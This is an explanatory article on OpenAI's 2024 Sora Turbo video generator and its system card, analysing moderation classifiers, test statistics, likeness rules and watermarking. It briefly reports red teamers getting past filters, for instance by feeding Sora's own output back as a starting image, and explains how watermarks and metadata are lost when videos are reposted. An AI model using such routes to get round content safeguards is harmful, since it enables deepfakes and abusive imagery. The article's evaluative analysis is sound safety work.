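# OpenAI's public release of Sora Turbo in December 2024 and its system card

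## What OpenAI released on 9 December 2024, and where it was available

Sora was a video generator made by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. It turned a text description, a picture or a video clip into a short video without sound. OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 but at first let only testers and invited artists use it. On 9 December 2024 it released a faster version, Sora Turbo, to people who paid for ChatGPT, in most countries outside Europe. Sora Turbo became known as Sora 1 after its successor, Sora 2, appeared in September 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

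OpenAI published the *Sora System Card* (2024) with the release. A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks, the tests made before release and the safeguards applied. Much of this one concerns classifiers, models that sort content into categories, which OpenAI used to decide whether to block a prompt, an upload or a finished video. A classifier's recall is the share of forbidden items that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If a classifier is given 100 forbidden prompts and flags 90 of them, along with 30 harmless ones, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75% (90 of 120 flags). Making a classifier quicker to block usually raises its recall and lowers its precision, and making it slower to block usually does the reverse.

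### How Sora made a video

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), the technical report that accompanied the February preview, is the fullest public description of the method. It outlines the design but leaves out the details of the model and its implementation. The December system card repeats this outline, so Sora Turbo presumably shared the design, though OpenAI did not explain why it was faster.

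A single 1080p frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) has about two million pixels, and 20 seconds of video at 30 frames a second would have more than a billion. OpenAI therefore trained a network to compress video, in both picture size and time, into a much smaller array of numbers. The space of such arrays is called a latent space. OpenAI trained Sora entirely in this space. Sora also generated its output there, and a separate network, the decoder, converted that output back into pixels.

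OpenAI then cut the compressed video into spacetime patches, blocks that each cover part of the picture over a stretch of time, so that a transformer could process it. Transformers, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work on sequences of tokens. In a chatbot the tokens are fragments of text, and in Sora they are the patches. A still image counts as a video with one frame, so the same model could learn from photographs and from clips of any length or shape. Earlier systems had usually cropped or trimmed everything to one size. A comparison model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes left the subject partly outside the picture, and Sora framed its subjects better.

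Sora was a diffusion model, so it made videos by removing noise from random static. In training, the transformer received noisy patches and a text describing the clip, and learned to predict the clean patches. To generate a video, it started with a grid of random patches, whose size set the video's length and shape. The transformer removed the noise over many steps, guided by the user's text, and the decoder turned the result into pictures.

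Because the model worked on many frames at once, it had some chance of keeping people and objects the same while they were out of sight, which is called object permanence. It is less clear how reliably it did this. In February OpenAI wrote that Sora managed it "often, though not always", while the system card described the problem as solved. OpenAI gave no measurement to support either statement.

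The model also had to learn which words go with which pictures, and that takes many videos with accurate captions. OpenAI trained a separate model to write highly descriptive captions and ran it over the whole training set, a technique it had developed for its image generator DALL·E 3. Users' prompts are usually much shorter than these captions, so OpenAI's language model GPT expanded each prompt into a long description before passing it to the video model. OpenAI could also change a request at this step, before any video was generated.

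OpenAI disclosed too little about the training videos for an outsider to tell whose footage had gone into the model. The system card lists public data, "mostly collected from industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls", as well as licensed material from partners and feedback from staff and testers. It names one partner, Shutterstock's Pond5.

### The product and its limits

OpenAI launched Sora Turbo on its own website, sora.com, on the third day of "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of announcements. The launch post, *Sora is here* (OpenAI, 2024), gives a maximum length of 20 seconds and a maximum resolution of 1080p, for videos in widescreen, vertical or square format. The February model could produce videos up to a minute long.

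Users could start from text, an image or an existing video. A storyboard tool let them specify what should appear at particular points in the clip. Remix altered an existing video based on the user's description of the change, and blend merged two videos into one. OpenAI had demonstrated both kinds of edit in the February report. Other tools extended or recut a clip. The site also had Featured and Recent feeds of other users' videos, so Sora was a place to publish videos as well as make them, which matters for the regional question below. At launch, only a small group of testers could upload pictures or footage of real people.

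A ChatGPT Plus account included up to 50 videos a month at 480p, roughly the sharpness of a DVD, or fewer at 720p. The Pro plan offered "10x more usage", which would be about 500 videos, with higher resolutions and longer clips. OpenAI gave no exact count for Pro in the post, and no prices for either plan. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, lists the plans at $20 and $200 a month in 2026. Agence France-Presse reported in February 2025 that Plus videos ran to around 20 seconds. That conflicts with OpenAI's offer of longer clips to Pro subscribers, because 20 seconds is the product's overall maximum. Either OpenAI had raised the Plus limit by then or the agency mistook the overall maximum for the Plus limit.

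Nobody under 18 could use Sora. Companies and universities on ChatGPT Team, Enterprise and Edu plans did not get access either. Some individual subscribers also had to wait. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024), an Associated Press report from the day after the launch, quotes a notice to new visitors that OpenAI had temporarily disabled account creation because of heavy traffic.

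In the launch post, OpenAI said Sora Turbo had "many limitations", including unrealistic physics and trouble with complex actions in longer clips, and that the technology was still too expensive to offer to everyone. It said it was releasing the model anyway "to give society time to explore its possibilities" and to work out norms and safeguards while the field was still advancing. In the system card, OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment, which means releasing a model in stages, observing how people use it and making adjustments.

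There is a real argument behind the phrase, because some harms depend on what people do with a video after it is made. OpenAI's own example is a scene of a protest, which is harmless as fiction but becomes disinformation when a user posts it as news. No test before release can establish how often people will do that. OpenAI could also point to nine months of limited use, in which more than 300 outside users in more than 60 countries had made over 500,000 requests. In October 2024, its product chief, Kevin Weil, had named safety and impersonation among the things the company still needed to get right before a release.

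The argument is weaker on what would happen after the launch. Learning from use protects the public only if the developer measures what happens and acts on it, and outsiders can judge that only if it publishes the results. OpenAI wrote that it intended to track how well its safeguards worked, but named no measure or date. It also had a commercial interest in the timing, since Pro subscribers paid partly for a bigger Sora allowance.

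### Why Europe had to wait

People in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) could not use Sora at launch. The reason is not entirely clear, because OpenAI gave only partial explanations and journalists filled in the rest.

In a footnote to the launch post, OpenAI mentions the exclusion and promises to expand access "in the coming months", but gives no reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the launch livestream that the company would try its hardest to launch in Europe but had no timeline, as the technology site Futurism reported. According to *OpenAI launches Sora video generator in EU, Britain* (2025), an Agence France-Presse report in The Peninsula, Altman also wrote that day that the delay was to "comply with regulation", and warned that some future products might reach Europe late or never.

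The most specific explanation came a day later, when Hersey (2024), in *OpenAI video generator Sora not rolling out in UK, EU*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that OpenAI blamed additional compliance requirements and cited rules on online safety and content moderation. Gray (2026), in *Sora UK 2026*, a Gizmodo guide to virtual private networks, says instead that OpenAI gave no specific reason for leaving out the UK. Hersey's account deserves more weight because it draws on the company's own answer and was written within a day or so of the launch.

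OpenAI's answer is plausible. Laws of that kind, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, put duties on services that show one user's content to another, as Sora's public feeds did. But a company's account of its own motives is limited evidence, and OpenAI risks little by blaming regulation, which also puts some pressure on the regulators. The answer also doesn't explain why Sora was unavailable in Switzerland, where neither EU nor UK law applies. OpenAI may have treated the whole region as one market.

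Futurism noted that OpenAI had brought ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode to Europe several weeks late, probably because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and suggested that regulation might again be the obstacle. It also listed impersonation, copyright and abusive imagery as possible concerns. Futurism based these explanations on precedent, not on a statement from OpenAI about Sora. ChatGPT was already available in all these countries, so a data-protection problem would have had to come from something particular to Sora, conceivably its training on video, which is full of recognizable people.

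Two other European laws are unlikely to explain Sora's later release in Europe. The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, months after Sora opened there. The Digital Markets Act binds only the very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and OpenAI was not one of them in December 2024. OpenAI could still have spent some time preparing early for the AI Act, but none of its public statements show that it did.

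*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a broader study from the AI policy research organization GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases reached the EU late or not at all. The share was 7% for the UK. The study identifies 68 such cases and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. In nine cases the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power, gaps in language support or a product that was not ready. Data protection was the most common regulatory obstacle, and it seemed to affect images, audio and live video more than text. The study finds no strong evidence that any other regulation, including the AI Act, delayed a release.

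These figures make it more plausible that regulation of some kind delayed Sora, but they do not establish the cause. The study counts language models, and Sora was a video model. The researchers also inferred causes from public sources, so for Sora they would have relied on much the same statements. The general pattern points to data protection, whereas OpenAI named online safety and content moderation to MLex, and a base rate from other products cannot show which explanation is correct for Sora.

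OpenAI opened Sora in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland on 28 February 2025, 81 days after the first release. The Peninsula's report of the opening mentions no change in the law, regulator's approval or new safeguard. These countries have several different legal systems, so opening in all of them on one day suggests a single decision inside the company more than a series of separate clearances. OpenAI may have finished its compliance work, or it may equally have found enough computing capacity for another large group of users, after demand at launch forced it to stop taking sign-ups. OpenAI gave regulation as the reason for the delay, but the published evidence doesn't show which rule it meant or what it did in those 81 days to comply.

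### Closure in 2026

OpenAI released the successor, Sora 2, with synchronized speech and sound on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). It withdrew the older model from American users on 13 March 2026, according to *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, a notice on its community forum, which said that Sora 1 ran on older models and infrastructure. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was ending Sora. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the research team would continue simulating the physical world to advance robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired services, set 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, the interface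 through which other companies' software used Sora 2, and Gray confirmed in October that it had closed that day. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a plan to bring Sora back. Outside researchers cannot run new tests on Sora Turbo unless OpenAI brings back the 2024 model itself, so the available evidence is what the company and its users published while it was running.

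## What the system card tested and what its numbers show

Sora Turbo checked a request several times before the user saw a video. OpenAI described these checks in the system card but published test results for only a few of them: a classifier that looked for children in images, the checks on nudity and suggestive content, and a filter for deceptive election videos. OpenAI had also developed tests for violence and self-harm but left out the results.

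### The path of a request

The first check was the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API, which other developers use to screen content. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), the version introduced in September 2024 could judge images as well as text and was more accurate than the old one, especially outside English. Sora refused a request if the classifier found a violation in the prompt or an upload. OpenAI also kept blocklists of forbidden text and had GPT remove the names of public figures when it expanded a prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* shows that the company had used both methods for its image generator.

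OpenAI also checked uploads for child sexual abuse material. Safer, a tool from the child-protection organization Thorn, compared each file with known material. OpenAI rejected confirmed matches and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A second Thorn tool looked for uncatalogued abuse images. OpenAI's own under-18 classifier then estimated whether a picture showed a minor or the text referred to one. Sora would not animate a picture of a real-looking child. It could make videos of children from text alone, with much stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content.

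Sora took at least a few seconds to render a video, and OpenAI used that time to run a slower moderation check. A customized GPT model reviewed the prompt, any upload and the output together, so it could catch a harmless picture paired with a harmful instruction. OpenAI tuned the model for high precision on a few topics, including deceptive content and third-party content.

Output classifiers then checked a sample of frames from the finished video for nudity, minors, violence and misuse of a person's likeness, and could block the video before the user saw it. The child-safety classifiers sampled two frames a second and the election check sampled one, so in a 20-second clip at 30 frames a second they checked 40 and 20 of the 600 frames, respectively. Neighboring frames usually look alike, so sampling probably missed little, but OpenAI published no test of how much it missed.

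After that, the system relied more on people. Human reviewers added another check for child safety, users could report videos, and OpenAI monitored patterns of use. It could remove a video or penalize the user who made it, and the user could respond. OpenAI published no figures on how quickly or how often these measures worked.

Using several checks helps only if they miss different violations. Two checks that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Several of Sora's checks used related OpenAI models, so they probably missed some of the same violations.

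### Red teaming and early use

Red teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system produce what it should refuse. From September 2024 into December, outside testers in nine countries did this for OpenAI, using versions of Sora whose safeguards varied in completeness. They tested more than 15,000 generations. Early in 2024, testers had also examined a version without the product's safeguards. OpenAI thanked 20 people and one company, Scale AI, by name. For GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model released earlier in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024).

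Sora's testers found gaps in the checks on both uploads and finished videos, and OpenAI responded by adjusting its blocklists, prompt filters and classifier thresholds. It is hard to tell how well the safeguards worked afterward, because OpenAI did not report how many of the 15,000 generations broke its rules or how often testers could still get past the tightened filters. Testing also ran into the month of the release, so OpenAI had little time to fix any problems found late.

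The artists and other invited users left a much larger record, with more than 500,000 requests. Most of them presumably wanted to make films and art, so their requests are better evidence about ordinary use than about abuse. Their feedback pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction from the red teaming, leading it to conclude that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than a general tool like ChatGPT allows. OpenAI therefore knew before the launch that blocking too much would hinder artists.

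### Finding children in images

OpenAI tested the under-18 classifier on 4,974 images. OpenAI wanted it to flag realistic images of children and pass everything else, including non-sexual cartoons and drawings of children.

| Type of image | Images | Flagged as a child | Correct, from the counts | Correct, as OpenAI printed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
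| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI appears to have swapped the percentages for the two groups of adults, but its headline results are correct. The classifier flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 images of realistic children, a recall of 97.86%. It flagged 1,921 images in all, so its precision was 80.95%. Of the 366 images it flagged wrongly, 323 showed fictitious children. At that rate, Sora would have refused about three in ten uploads of cartoon children that OpenAI's policy allowed.

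The precision figure applies only to the test set's mix of images. That set had more realistic children than realistic adults, which is unlikely to be true of real uploads. Suppose users upload 10,000 realistic pictures, 100 of children and 9,900 of adults. At the same error rates, the classifier would flag about 98 of the children and 260 of the adults. Only 98 of the 358 flags would be correct, so precision would fall to about 27%. The swapped percentages matter here because using the printed 99.28% for realistic adults would give only 71 wrong flags and a precision of about 58%.

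Low precision may still be acceptable. In the example, Sora misses two children, and the 260 adults lose only the chance to animate a picture. But if staff had to review every flag, they would spend nearly three-quarters of their time on pictures of adults.

The results also depend on who was in the pictures. Age classifiers presumably make most of their mistakes near age 18, so a test set of mostly small children would give a higher recall than one of mostly teenagers. OpenAI did not give the ages of the people in its test set. It acknowledged that such models can be racially biased, for example by underestimating the ages of people from some groups, but it published no breakdown by race.

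Sora's 97.37% figure for adults may not have held up on other pictures or at a more cautious setting. OpenAI adapted Sora's classifier for the image generator that it added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports almost the same results for realistic children, with a recall of 97% and a precision of 80%, but the new classifier correctly labeled only 77.6% of realistic adults. The two results are not directly comparable, because OpenAI tuned the new classifier to treat doubtful cases as children and had it sort images into three groups instead of two.

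### Blocking nudity

OpenAI tested its checks for nudity and suggestive content on about 200 samples that broke its rules. The input checks stopped 97.25% of them, and the whole system, including the output checks, stopped 97.59%. OpenAI called these figures accuracy, but they measure recall because every sample was a violation.

With 200 samples, a result like this rests on about five failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated data to compare ways of calculating the margin of error for small tests. The usual formula gave ranges that were too narrow. With 100 samples, its 95% ranges contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers Wilson for pass-or-fail results. For a success rate p in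 n samples, the Wilson limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If Sora's safeguards stopped 195 of 200 samples, the interval runs from 94.3% to 98.9%. Between about 1% and 6% of such requests could therefore have got through. That range covers only the luck of the draw. It makes no allowance for users who write different kinds of requests from the ones in the test.

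Neither published percentage matches a whole number of samples out of 200. The smallest sample that produces both is 291, with eight violations passing the input checks and seven of those also passing the output checks. OpenAI may instead have averaged several results. By these percentages, the output checks stopped only about one in eight of the violations that reached them, but this estimate is very rough because so few did. The output checks may have been weak, or some of the remaining requests may have produced harmless videos that didn't need blocking. OpenAI did not report what those videos showed.

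The bigger problem is that the test contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored 100%. OpenAI's tests of its March 2025 image generator show the trade-off between blocking forbidden images and allowing acceptable ones. On 364 erotic-content examples from human red teaming, the generator's filters scored 97.1% for keeping out forbidden images and 91.2% for allowing acceptable ones. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first score rose to 97.9% and the second fell to 88.4%. Sora must also have blocked some harmless requests to reach 97.59%, but OpenAI did not report how many.

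### Deceptive election videos

OpenAI tested its election filter on about 500 synthetic prompts and reported a recall of 98.23% and a precision of 88.80%, so about one in nine of the prompts it flagged was harmless. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 were deceptive, so readers cannot work out what share of the harmless prompts the filter blocked. That share would be about 12% if half of the prompts were deceptive and about 4% if a quarter were.

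Synthetic prompts are probably an easier test than real ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write synthetic examples for its Sora evaluations, and the election filter was also a language model. One GPT model may easily detect deception in text written by another. A real user trying to mislead voters has a reason to disguise the request, or can add the false claim after making the video, as in OpenAI's protest example.

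### How OpenAI tested Sora 2

OpenAI used a better test design for Sora Turbo's successor, Sora 2. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes running thousands of adversarial prompts through a version of the model that does not refuse requests, grading the resulting videos, and measuring how many unsafe ones the safeguards blocked and how many harmless ones they let through. Because OpenAI generated the videos first, every unsafe one tested the output checks. Hardly any samples reached those checks in Sora Turbo's nudity test.

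| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 3.80% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 95.52% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 0.89% |

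OpenAI reported that Sora 2's over-blocking ranged from about 1% of harmless content for extremism to 5.4% for self-harm. It also published results for violence and self-harm, which it had not done in 2024. But it gave no sample size for any category, so outsiders cannot calculate margins of error. It published no new results for the under-18 classifier, and referred readers to the 2024 card for details of its protections against child abuse material.

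The nudity scores, 96.04% and 98.40%, lie on either side of Sora Turbo's 97.59%. They do not show whether the safeguards improved, because OpenAI used different prompts and a different method, and the choice of prompts can change the results a great deal. On thousands of red-team conversations, for example, the March 2025 image generator scored 97.1% for avoiding forbidden images and 85.6% for not refusing acceptable requests. On prompts that OpenAI chose to resemble real use, it scored lower for avoiding forbidden images (93.2%) but much higher for not refusing acceptable requests (99.3%).

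OpenAI has not always reported over-blocking since then. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a later image generator, reports the share of hostile prompts that led to an unsafe image and whether the differences from the previous version are statistically significant, but it gives no figure for harmless requests that the system blocked.

### The judgment on catastrophic risk

OpenAI also considered Sora under its policy on catastrophic risks. The version then in force, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI committed to rating the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

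In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of significant risk from Sora in cybersecurity, CBRN or autonomy. It reported no tests in these areas, reasoning that such risks come from models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, which a video generator did not do. That is a good argument for a product that made short, silent clips. However, OpenAI later found a way to test an image model, ChatGPT Images 2.5, by asking it to draw its answers to biology and cybersecurity questions. It found that neither version reached its "High" threshold in either area.

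Persuasion was a more serious possibility, and OpenAI acknowledged that Sora could pose a risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or money). It pointed to its limits on depicting public figures and its tools for marking videos as AI-made. But it gave no persuasion rating, before or after safeguards, and reported no experiment on whether Sora's videos changed what people believed. Four months earlier, OpenAI had used human participants to measure how persuasive GPT-4o's text and voice were.

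A laboratory experiment could have shown whether people mistook Sora's videos for real footage and whether a false clip was more convincing than the same claim in writing. It would have captured only part of the risk, because a video's effect depends heavily on who posts it and what they claim it shows. The framework set "medium" persuasion at roughly the level of typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, and "high" at the level of a "country-wide change agent". By releasing Sora, OpenAI implied that it rated the risk medium or lower, but it published nothing that would let anyone check that rating.

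OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework four months after the launch. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria and needed solutions at the level of society. It said it would instead rely on rules against political manipulation, investigations of misuse, and wider efforts to label AI content.

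Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts disagreed about the change. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized OpenAI in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* for downgrading or excluding key risk areas. OpenAI has a point that a misleading video rarely causes harm on the scale of a biological attack. But the old framework set a level of persuasive ability above which OpenAI would not release a model, and the rules that replaced it deal mainly with misuse. The change made little practical difference for Sora, since OpenAI had never published a rating for it.

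In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among the risks it covers, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

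## Uploads of real people, and how Sora videos were marked

Deepfakes are fabricated videos of real people, and they need not contain any nudity or violence. One could show a politician conceding an election, for example. Besides its content filters, OpenAI had two defenses against deepfakes. It limited how users could bring a real person into a video, and it marked videos so that others could tell where they came from.

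### Who could upload a picture of a person

At launch, most users could not start a video from a photo or clip of a real person. OpenAI gave this ability to "a subset of users", which it described in the launch post as a small group of early testers. It applied particularly strict moderation to this group and did not let them upload pictures of minors.

In practice, Sora also blocked pictures of invented people. Users who tried to upload "media containing people" got a message that their accounts did not support it, according to *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. One of them complained that Sora had refused a picture of an invented person from OpenAI's own image generator, DALL·E 3. *OpenAI just gave ChatGPT Plus users unlimited access to Sora*, an article by Morrison on the technology site Tom's Guide, likewise reported that Plus subscribers could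 not animate images of people, "real or AI-generated". OpenAI did not explain the wider block, but there were good reasons for it. Software cannot reliably tell a realistic AI picture from a photo, so an exception for invented people would have let in some photos of real ones. Red teamers had also used Sora's own output as a starting image for forbidden videos that they could not get from a single prompt.

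It is less clear who was in the pilot. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Sora video generator for ChatGPT subscribers* says that only Pro subscribers could animate photos of people. In *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, one user remembered a notice in the product saying the same, another had read that a Pro account did not help, and a Pro subscriber had uploaded pictures of people but got poor videos. All Pro subscribers may have had the feature, or only some. If all did, the pilot was open to anyone willing to pay $200 a month, which is hard to reconcile with "a small group of early testers".

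Users could still generate videos of invented people from text, such as an old fisherman mending a net. The Associated Press report on ABC News wrongly said that OpenAI "won't let most users depict people" and that only invited testers could make videos of humans. One forum user got videos of people from text while Sora was rejecting the same user's uploads, and WIRED later generated videos of people from text too. TechCrunch's launch-day report, reposted as Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI is only letting some Sora users create videos of real people* (2024), describes the limit correctly in its text, but its headline can be misread in the same way.

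### Names in prompts

Users could also ask for a real person by name. When GPT rewrote the prompt, it replaced public figures' names with descriptions of their specific attributes. A request for a named senator at a lectern might become one for a gray-haired man in a dark suit, leaving the video model no name to connect with a face. OpenAI also filtered prompts meant to show individuals in harmful or misleading ways.

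For private people, OpenAI claimed only that rewriting prompts reduced the risk of producing an unwanted likeness from a name. Names were probably a small part of the danger to them. A video model can draw a face from a name only if the two appeared together often enough in its training data, which is likely for a film star but not for a schoolteacher. A single uploaded photo can give the model anyone's face. The limit on uploads was therefore the main protection for most people, since the rule on names mainly protected the famous.

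Similarly, if a user asked for a video in the style of a named living artist, the system was designed to rewrite the request. OpenAI defended borrowing from other artists' styles as a long creative tradition, but said it was being conservative while it learned how artists used Sora. The rule covered a video's style and did nothing to prevent impersonation.

OpenAI published no tests of these measures, so nobody outside the company knows how often a prompt with a famous name still produced a recognizable face. OpenAI also did not apply the rule on public figures to all its products. By July 2025, it acknowledged in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) that ChatGPT's image generator could often depict a public figure from a text prompt, and it offered public figures a form to opt out.

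### The case for a pilot

OpenAI limited uploads of real people to a pilot because the feature was both useful and dangerous. Artists had told the company that animating a picture of a person was a powerful tool, and some paying customers were angry to find it missing. One called Sora "nearly useless" without it. But users could also put a former partner or a company's finance director into a scene that never happened. Red teamers had found that users could turn harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deepfake videos. Starting with a few users limits the damage while a company finds out which safeguards fail.

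OpenAI published no results from the pilot, so outsiders could not tell when wider access would be safe. It did not say how many testers there were, how it chose them or how long the pilot would last. It also did not say how low the rate of misuse would have to be before everyone got access. OpenAI had a reason to keep its detection methods private, since the details could help abusers, but totals of uploads, blocked videos and confirmed violations would have revealed little about those methods.

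Even a pilot with no misuse would have been limited evidence. If testers made 1,000 uploads and abused none of them, the true rate of abuse could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about 0.3% (3 divided by the number of uploads). Over a million uploads, that would allow up to about 3,000 abusive videos. This calculation also assumes that later users behave like the testers, but early testers who know that the company is watching them closely are probably more careful than the general public.

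### Later rules on likeness

OpenAI said at launch that it intended to let more users upload media showing real people as it refined its deepfake protections. It does not appear to have announced that all Sora Turbo users could do so. Its July 2025 policy required a real person's explicit consent before anyone edited an image or video of them, but the policy covered ChatGPT as well as Sora, so it is not evidence that more Sora users had the feature by then.

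With Sora 2, in September 2025, OpenAI let people decide how their own likeness was used. Sora 2 did not accept uploaded videos, and OpenAI restricted uploads of photos with realistic people in them. Users who wanted to appear in videos made a "cameo", later renamed a character. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos*, they recorded a short video of themselves while following instructions meant to verify their identity. They could then keep the likeness to themselves or share it with others, and could delete any video that used it. Under the December 2024 rule, the person in the photo had no such control, because OpenAI restricted who could upload and relied on those users to have permission.

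Consent given in advance did not prevent all abuse. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network*, a Washington Post report, says that the YouTuber Justine Ezarik let anyone use her cameo and asked people not to abuse it. One account posted a series of degrading clips of her before it was removed. Ezarik could delete such videos only after someone had made them.

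OpenAI later opened up the feature it had held back in 2024. According to *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, users could make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. OpenAI also now allowed pictures of children, which the 2024 pilot had excluded, under tighter moderation. An attestation is weaker than a cameo because the person in the photo takes no part in it. OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to these videos than to cameos, which partly makes up for this. It cited no results from the Sora Turbo pilot to support the change. The next day, it announced that it was closing Sora.

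### Three ways of marking a video

Every Sora video carried C2PA metadata, a record inside the file of how the content was made. The metadata is known publicly as Content Credentials, and C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. OpenAI signed the record with a secret cryptographic key, so anyone with suitable software could check that the signature was OpenAI's and that nobody had changed the record since. The signature could not reveal that a record was missing, so a video without C2PA data might be camera footage, the work of another generator, or a Sora video that had lost its record.

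Sora also added an animated visible watermark by default. Viewers could see it without software, so it was the only mark likely to help someone scrolling through a feed. But anybody could remove it, as PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) pointed out on launch day. By July 2025 at the latest, removing it to mislead people broke OpenAI's rules, which expressly banned hiding the use of AI.

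The remaining tool, which only OpenAI's staff could use, was a reverse video search that checked a suspect clip against Sora's output. OpenAI said the tool relied on "technical attributes of generations" and elsewhere mentioned fingerprinting, so it probably compared a compact numerical summary of the clip with summaries of Sora's videos. Such a summary can still match after compression has altered the file. Keeping the tool private made it harder for abusers to find out which edits would defeat it, but outsiders could not check how well it worked, and OpenAI published no error rate. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI called the Sora 1 system successful and said that the tools for Sora 2 could trace videos "with high accuracy", again without giving figures.

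Only subscribers to the $200 Pro plan could download videos without the visible watermark, according to PetaPixel and TechRadar's *Sora AI video generation is here and it’s so good*. Plus subscribers' downloads kept the watermark. The system card says that "paying users" could download videos without one. Taken literally, that would include everyone who could make a video at launch, since only ChatGPT subscribers could.

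OpenAI made the exception because artists who had used Sora before the launch said the watermark got in the way of their work. A filmmaker cannot easily use a five-second shot with a moving logo in a longer film, and an advertising client is unlikely to accept the logo either. As a compromise, OpenAI dropped the visible mark and kept the C2PA data, which does not affect the picture.

That was reasonable for professional work, but it weakened the protection where it mattered most, because Pro subscribers could make the longest and sharpest videos, which were the most likely to pass as real footage, and download them without a visible mark. The price would have deterred casual pranksters but not a fraud ring or a political campaign. OpenAI's launch documents also made no exception for videos of real people, so a Pro subscriber in the likeness pilot could presumably download those without a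 visible mark too.

OpenAI later closed much of that gap. OpenAI's *Characters* required a watermark on published Sora 2 videos with a person's likeness, except that Pro subscribers could download videos showing only themselves without a watermark. Under the March 2026 rule, videos made from photos of people always had a watermark when shared.

### What survives a repost

Suppose a Pro subscriber makes a realistic 20-second video of a riot, downloads it without the watermark and posts it on a social platform. The platform re-encodes the video, compressing it again into the platform's format. Another user saves that copy and posts it elsewhere as news.

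| Signal | In the downloaded file | In the reposted copy | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Present | Usually gone | Anyone with a C2PA reader, while it lasts |
| Visible watermark | Absent | Absent | Nobody |
| Match in the internal search | Probably | Probably, though OpenAI published no test | OpenAI staff |

The first platform can read the C2PA data when the file arrives and put an "AI-generated" label on the post. But that label is not part of the video file, so the second platform receives a file with neither label nor metadata. A journalist who finds the repost has no metadata to check and would have to ask OpenAI to run a search, but neither the launch post nor the system card describes a way to request one. If a Plus subscriber had made the video, the watermark would still be visible in the repost unless someone had deliberately removed it.

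OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that uploads, downloads and format changes can destroy C2PA metadata. It began adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to its images in May 2026 and to its audio in July. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it is more likely than metadata to survive re-encoding. OpenAI did not list an invisible watermark among Sora Turbo's marks.

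### How platforms treated the marks

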